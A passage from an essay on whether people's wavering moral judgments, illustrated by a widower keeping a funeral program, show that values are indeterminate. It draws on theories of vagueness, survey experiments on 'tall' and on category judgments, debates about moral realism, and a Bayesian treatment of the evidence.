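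It is harder to show that the variation would survive ideal reflection, because nobody has ever reflected ideally, so researchers have to extrapolate. Suppose people's flip rate on the case is 30 percent in the first month of reflection, 24 percent in the second and about 20 percent in the third. If the rate falls by a fifth every month, it should be 19.2 percent in the third month and will eventually approach zero. If instead the gap between the rate and a floor of 15 percent shrinks by two fifths every month, the rate should be 20.4 percent in the third month, and people will never stop wavering. Distinguishing 19.2 from 20.4 percent would take several thousand people. By the twelfth month the predictions are about 3 and 15 percent, which a much smaller study could tell apart, but researchers would still have to extrapolate from a year of reflection to ideal reflection.

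Even a flip rate of zero wouldn't prove that reflection yields a single verdict, because people may settle on different answers depending on where they start, as they did when pricing an annoying noise.

The premise that there is no verdict where ideal reflection finds none is philosophical, and its plausibility depends on what "ideal" means. If an ideal reflector knows everything, including what respect for the dead requires, the premise is clearly true, but studies of ordinary people could hardly show that she would find no verdict. If ideal reflection only means unlimited time, a clear head and all the ordinary facts, studies can give some evidence of where it would lead, but it might miss a verdict that exists.

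The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that someone who can't find the answer to a moral question can claim only to be uncertain. Saying that there is no answer is a further moral claim, which needs its own argument. A researcher who rules out noise and bias and then calls the remaining instability indeterminacy hasn't made that argument.

### Boundaries that nobody can find

Work on vague words shows how a verdict could exist and still escape ideal reflection. Suppose Ana is sure that the widower may keep the program for a week after the funeral, but not for fifty years. One more day never seems to make the difference between respect and disrespect. But if it never does, he may keep the program for fifty years. This is a version of the paradox of the heap, in which taking away one grain always seems to leave a heap, yet eventually no grains are left. In *The Psychology of Vagueness*, Alxatib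 and Pelletier trace the paradox to Eubulides in the fourth century BCE.

Dougherty's *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics* gives the example of a zygote that slowly develops into a child in an artificial incubator. At some point we assign the developing human a higher moral status than a cat. Dougherty asks whether it gains that status at a specific millisecond.

Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson and Roy Sorensen, think that vague words have exact boundaries of this kind. *Can Vagueness Cut Out at Any Order* describes Williamson as holding that a language has exactly one correct sharp interpretation. Roughly, he thinks we can't find the boundaries because they depend on how people use words, in such a complicated way that an unnoticeable difference in use would have moved them. Suppose keeping the program becomes disrespectful after exactly 1,000 days. If people had talked slightly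 differently about the dead, the limit would have been 1,001 days, and Ana's judgments would have been the same. So even if she guessed the limit correctly, it would be by luck.

If Williamson is right, the researcher's data could all be accurate and her conclusion still false. Ana would waver around 1,000 days however long she reflected, even though there was a fact about the limit. Showing that no investigation could settle the matter wouldn't help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neither conceptual analysis nor empirical research can settle whether a man 1.8 metres tall is tall. Epistemicists accept this and still think that he either is or isn't.

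On semantic theories, by contrast, our use of a vague word leaves its meaning open. In supervaluationism, a vague word has several acceptable sharpenings, or ways of making it precise. Alxatib and Pelletier illustrate this with three cut-offs for "tall", at 177, 180 and 182 centimetres. It is true that a man of 185 centimetres is tall, because he is tall on all three. A man of 179 centimetres is tall on only one, so it is neither true nor false that he is tall. Similarly, if some acceptable sharpenings of Ana's value set the limit at two years and others at four, it would be neither true nor false that her value permits day 1,000. Oddly, it would still be true that there is a last permissible day, because every sharpening has one, even though no particular day is the last on all of them.

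Subvaluationism uses the same sharpenings but counts a statement as true if it holds on at least one of them. Keeping the program on day 1,000 would then be both respectful and disrespectful, so two verdicts would follow from Ana's value rather than none.

In *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, the philosopher Crispin Wright (1995) argues that epistemicists must make it credible that sharp cut-offs exist and explain why we can't locate them. Williamson's point about luck addresses the second demand. To argue that the cut-offs exist, Williamson appeals mainly to classical logic, in which every statement is either true or false. Rival theories have to modify this logic somewhere. Wright thinks good answers to both demands would make epistemicism very competitive, because its rivals have technical problems.

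The argument from logic applies to "disrespectful" as much as to "tall", but its conclusion is harder to accept in ethics. A duty that begins on day 1,001 can't guide anyone's conduct if nobody could ever discover it. So someone who thinks moral requirements must be able to guide people has a reason to believe that ideal reflection would find any moral verdict there is, even if she accepts hidden boundaries for height.

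### Thresholds for "tall"

In *On the Psychology of Vague Predicates*, Bonini, Osherson and colleagues (1999), including Williamson, looked for evidence in how people use vague words. They gave questionnaires to Italian students, 652 of them by Alxatib and Pelletier's count. Some students stated the smallest height that makes it true to say that a man is tall, and others the greatest height that makes it false. The two ranges should overlap if borderline men are both tall and not tall, and have a gap between them if borderline men are neither.

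In one of the studies, there was a gap between the height at which "tall" became true, 180 centimetres on average, and the height at which it stopped being false, 164. For "old", the ages were 77 and 62. Supervaluationism predicts such gaps, but Bonini and colleagues also found them for quantities that have an exact value the students didn't know. On average, students said that a man is at least of average height for a 30-year-old Italian from 171 centimetres, and below average up to 150. Bonini and colleagues think both kinds of gap arise because people would rather withhold a word than apply it wrongly. They conclude that people represent vague words the same way as words with sharp boundaries whose location they don't know.

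This is a conclusion about psychology. People could treat "tall" as if it had a hidden boundary even if it had none.

Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach argue in *Vagueness, Logic and Use* that the questions were also faulty. The instructions asked for the smallest height that makes a man tall, but students completed a sentence that stated only that a man is tall if he is at least a given number of centimetres. Someone who thinks men are tall from 170 centimetres could truthfully write 180. Serchuk and colleagues gave Canadian students either the original questions in English or revised ones that asked only for the boundary. The table shows the average answers in centimetres.

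| | "Tall" is true from | "Tall" is false up to | At least average from | Below average up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Italian students, original wording** | 179.6 | 164.1 | 171.5 | 150.5 |
| **Canadian students, original wording** | 182.5 | 177.3 | 173.5 | 170.3 |
| **Canadian students, revised wording** | 166.9 | 173.5 | 164.9 | 167.7 |

With the revised wording, the gap for "tall" turned into an overlap, and the gap for "old" disappeared. But the new questions seem to have confused people too. Answers about the greatest height at which a man isn't tall had a standard deviation of 68 centimetres, so some students must have written absurd heights. The students also said, on average, that a man becomes "old" at 39. Serchuk and colleagues sensibly don't treat the overlap as support for any theory.

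They doubt that this kind of experiment could support one. An epistemicist can explain an overlap by supposing that people near an unknown boundary are bold rather than cautious. The results for "tall" and "average height" might be similar because students treated the sharp term as vague, since people often call someone "average height" without meaning an exact figure. The questions also presuppose a boundary, and on Williamson's own theory nobody is justified in saying where it is.

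Alxatib and Pelletier showed 76 students a picture of five men in a police line-up. Instead of asking for a boundary, they asked whether statements about the men were true or false, with "can't tell" as a third option. For a man of 5 feet 11 inches (180 centimetres), 45 percent answered that "he is tall" was false, and 67 percent answered that "he is not tall" was false, so at least 12 percent must have rejected both statements. Fewer than 10 percent chose "can't tell" for either statement, though it would have been the natural answer for people who thought there was a boundary they didn't know. Alxatib and Pelletier take this as support for truth-value gaps. They combine the gaps with ideas from subvaluationism, because students were also willing to call the man "tall and not tall". A referee suggested that people may avoid "can't tell" because it sounds like giving up.

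A moral version of Bonini's experiment would ask how long the widower may keep the program. The results would be as hard to interpret as Ana's bracket of one to five years under opposed wordings.

### From changed answers to fuzzy categories

Psychologists studying everyday categories made a similar inference from unstable judgments decades ago. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students in two sessions whether each of 540 things belonged to a category. In both sessions, the students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't. On intermediate cases such as bookends, they disagreed with each other and frequently changed their answers between sessions. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories are fuzzy, with no clear boundary between members and non-members.

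A sharp boundary would produce the same changes if people's judgments were noisy. Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed the data using a model in which people compare a thing with their idea of a typical member and say yes if the similarity exceeds a threshold. After adjustment for differences between categories, other students' typicality ratings explained about 86 percent of the variation in how often people said yes. If bookends lie near the threshold, a small disturbance can change the answer, as in the lean-and-disturbance model.

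Some of the exceptions had other causes. People classed tomatoes and olives as fruit more often than their typicality would suggest, perhaps because they knew the botanical definition. Someone who wavers over tomatoes may have two definitions in mind, one culinary and one botanical, each of which gives a clear answer.

If borderline cases were like forgotten facts, people should notice that they don't know the answer, and letting them say so should make their answers more consistent. In *The Rumsfeld Effect*, Hampton, Aina and colleagues (2012) gave some students only the options "true" and "false", and others a third option for anything they weren't completely sure about. All of them answered again a week later. The third option raised consistency on general knowledge from 82 to 90 percent, but consistency on category judgments stayed at about 82 percent. In another experiment, the third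 option again helped with general knowledge but not with personal ethical beliefs or aspirations. When students were unsure about a fact, they gave the same answer the next time in 91 percent of cases. For the two personal topics, the figures were 58 and 77 percent.

Hampton and colleagues think these results create a problem for Bonini and colleagues, who would have to explain why people seem unaware of their own ignorance. Epistemicists have a possible explanation. Someone who has never learned the capital of Mongolia finds nothing relevant in her memory, and will find nothing next week either, whereas Ana can think of plenty of considerations about the program but can't tell which side of the boundary they put it on.

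The results also count against the view that values give clear verdicts up to a definite edge and none beyond it. If people could recognise such an edge, they would have repeated their "unsure" answers about ethics more often. Borderline cases seem to have borderline cases of their own, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses as higher-order vagueness. The evidence about ethics is more limited than the evidence about categories, because Hampton and colleagues tested only one set of 30 ethical statements on 44 students. Still, a researcher probably can't identify indeterminate cases just by offering an "unsure" option and asking once.

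### Disagreement and moral realism

Philosophers have used disagreement between people to argue about morality as a whole. Moral realists believe in moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion, and their critics ask why informed, reasonable people don't converge on them. Realists often blame self-interest, bias or mistakes about ordinary facts, and so deny that the disagreement would survive ideal reflection. In the 1990s, Russ Shafer-Landau added the reply that moral words may be vague, so some disputes may concern borderline cases where there is no fact to converge on. Those disputes wouldn't count against moral facts in other cases.

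Lukas Gloor holds a similar view but calls it anti-realism. In *I’m an anti-realist because I think morality is underdetermined*, he accepts that some moral facts exist in a weak sense, but predicts that experts wouldn't agree beyond some self-evident principles, even if they could consult a superintelligent oracle. Realists can accept this prediction if they think morality leaves many questions open, so the dispute is partly about labels. The prediction goes well beyond the evidence, since even the longest experiments on moral judgment lasted only weeks.

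Don Loeb argues, more radically, that moral words may be incoherent and, like "round square", refer to nothing. People seem to treat moral statements as claims about objective facts, but also in ways that don't fit such claims, and both may be part of what moral words mean. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord's reply, *Moral Semantics and Empirical Enquiry*, attributes to Loeb the claims that the choice between theories of morality depends crucially on research into what ordinary people think and say, and that this research might support "moral incoherentism". A realist can answer that people may have confused beliefs about something and still talk about it, just as sailors who thought whales were fish were still talking about whales.

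A milder possibility is that moral language varies. In *Indeterminacy and variability in meta-ethics*, Gill doubts philosophers' assumption that ordinary moral talk is uniform enough to settle, for example, whether moral reasons are absolute or relative. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has defended a related view, that moral language is too mixed for a single theory to fit all of it. *Problems for Michael Gill’s semantic pluralism* explains that, on Gill's account, even one person can mean different things by the same moral word in different contexts. When Ana said on Monday that keeping the program was wrong, she might have meant that it broke a rule binding on everyone. When she said on Friday that it wasn't wrong, she might have meant only that it didn't offend her own standards. If so, she didn't contradict herself. But Ana and her brother might then also mean different things when they seem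 to disagree, and realists can object that moral disagreements are usually genuine.

These claims about language concern what sort of statement a moral verdict is, so they don't show that a value gives no verdict on a particular case. If moral words refer to nothing, it isn't true that the company should delete the program or that a railway should prevent its trains from colliding. Loeb's argument, if it works, applies to easy and hard cases alike, so it can't help a researcher find the indeterminate ones.

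### How the conclusion depends on what values are

On some theories, a person's values are just her dispositions to judge. If Ana values respect for the dead, that just means she is disposed to condemn certain acts as disrespectful. On this view, apart from passing errors, her judgments can't be wrong about what she values, so their instability is direct evidence that her value is indeterminate.

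Such a theory still needs a threshold for how strong a disposition must be to settle a verdict. Suppose Ana says "delete" in 70 percent of careful sessions. Her value favours deletion if a simple majority is enough, but it gives no verdict if 90 percent is required. In the first kidney experiment, about one in six people gave their usual answer less than 70 percent of the time on each controversial pair. A 70 percent rule would class about a sixth of those cases as indeterminate, while a majority rule would class hardly any. More sessions would measure the dispositions more precisely but wouldn't show which rule is right.

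Other theories identify a person's values with what she would judge after ideal reflection, which makes the premise linking reflection to values true by definition. On these theories, Ana's present wavering matters only as evidence of what she would judge. If she wavers less each month, that is some evidence that she would reach a verdict after ideal reflection.

If moral facts are independent of anyone's judgment, wavering is mainly evidence about how reliably people detect them. Suppose a researcher initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a case has no verdict, and expects careful people to waver on 90 percent of cases without one. Let w be the share of cases with a verdict on which they waver anyway. Once she sees them waver, Bayes' rule gives

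chance of no verdict = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × w)

If values are dispositions to judge, careful people should rarely waver on a case that has a verdict. If w, the rate at which they waver on such cases, is 5 percent, then seeing them waver raises the chance that a case has no verdict to 82 percent. If moral facts can be hard to see, w might be 60 percent, and the chance rises only to 27 percent. Nobody can measure w directly for moral questions without already knowing which of them have a verdict, so people who hold different theories of value can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same data.

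Stability has the same limitation. In 1990, British law set a limit of 14 days on growing human embryos in the laboratory. Imagine an embryologist who has followed the rule for decades and always says that an experiment is acceptable on day 13 and wrong on day 15. Her respect for developing human life may give her a reason to stop early, and biology gives some reason to stop at around two weeks, when the axis of the body first appears, but neither singles out an exact day. If the law had set the limit at 12 days, she would apply that limit just as consistently. Her flip rate is zero, yet unless the epistemicists are right, her value doesn't determine where the line falls.

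Judgments can also be unstable when the underlying value is definite. Suppose a father wants to give each of his three children the same total, counting what he has already given them. Each time he goes through forty years of loans, school fees and wedding presents, he forgets something different and changes his mind about whom he owes the most. If he has lost half the receipts, his judgment may never settle, however long he thinks. But his value still determines each child's share exactly, and anyone with a complete record could calculate it.
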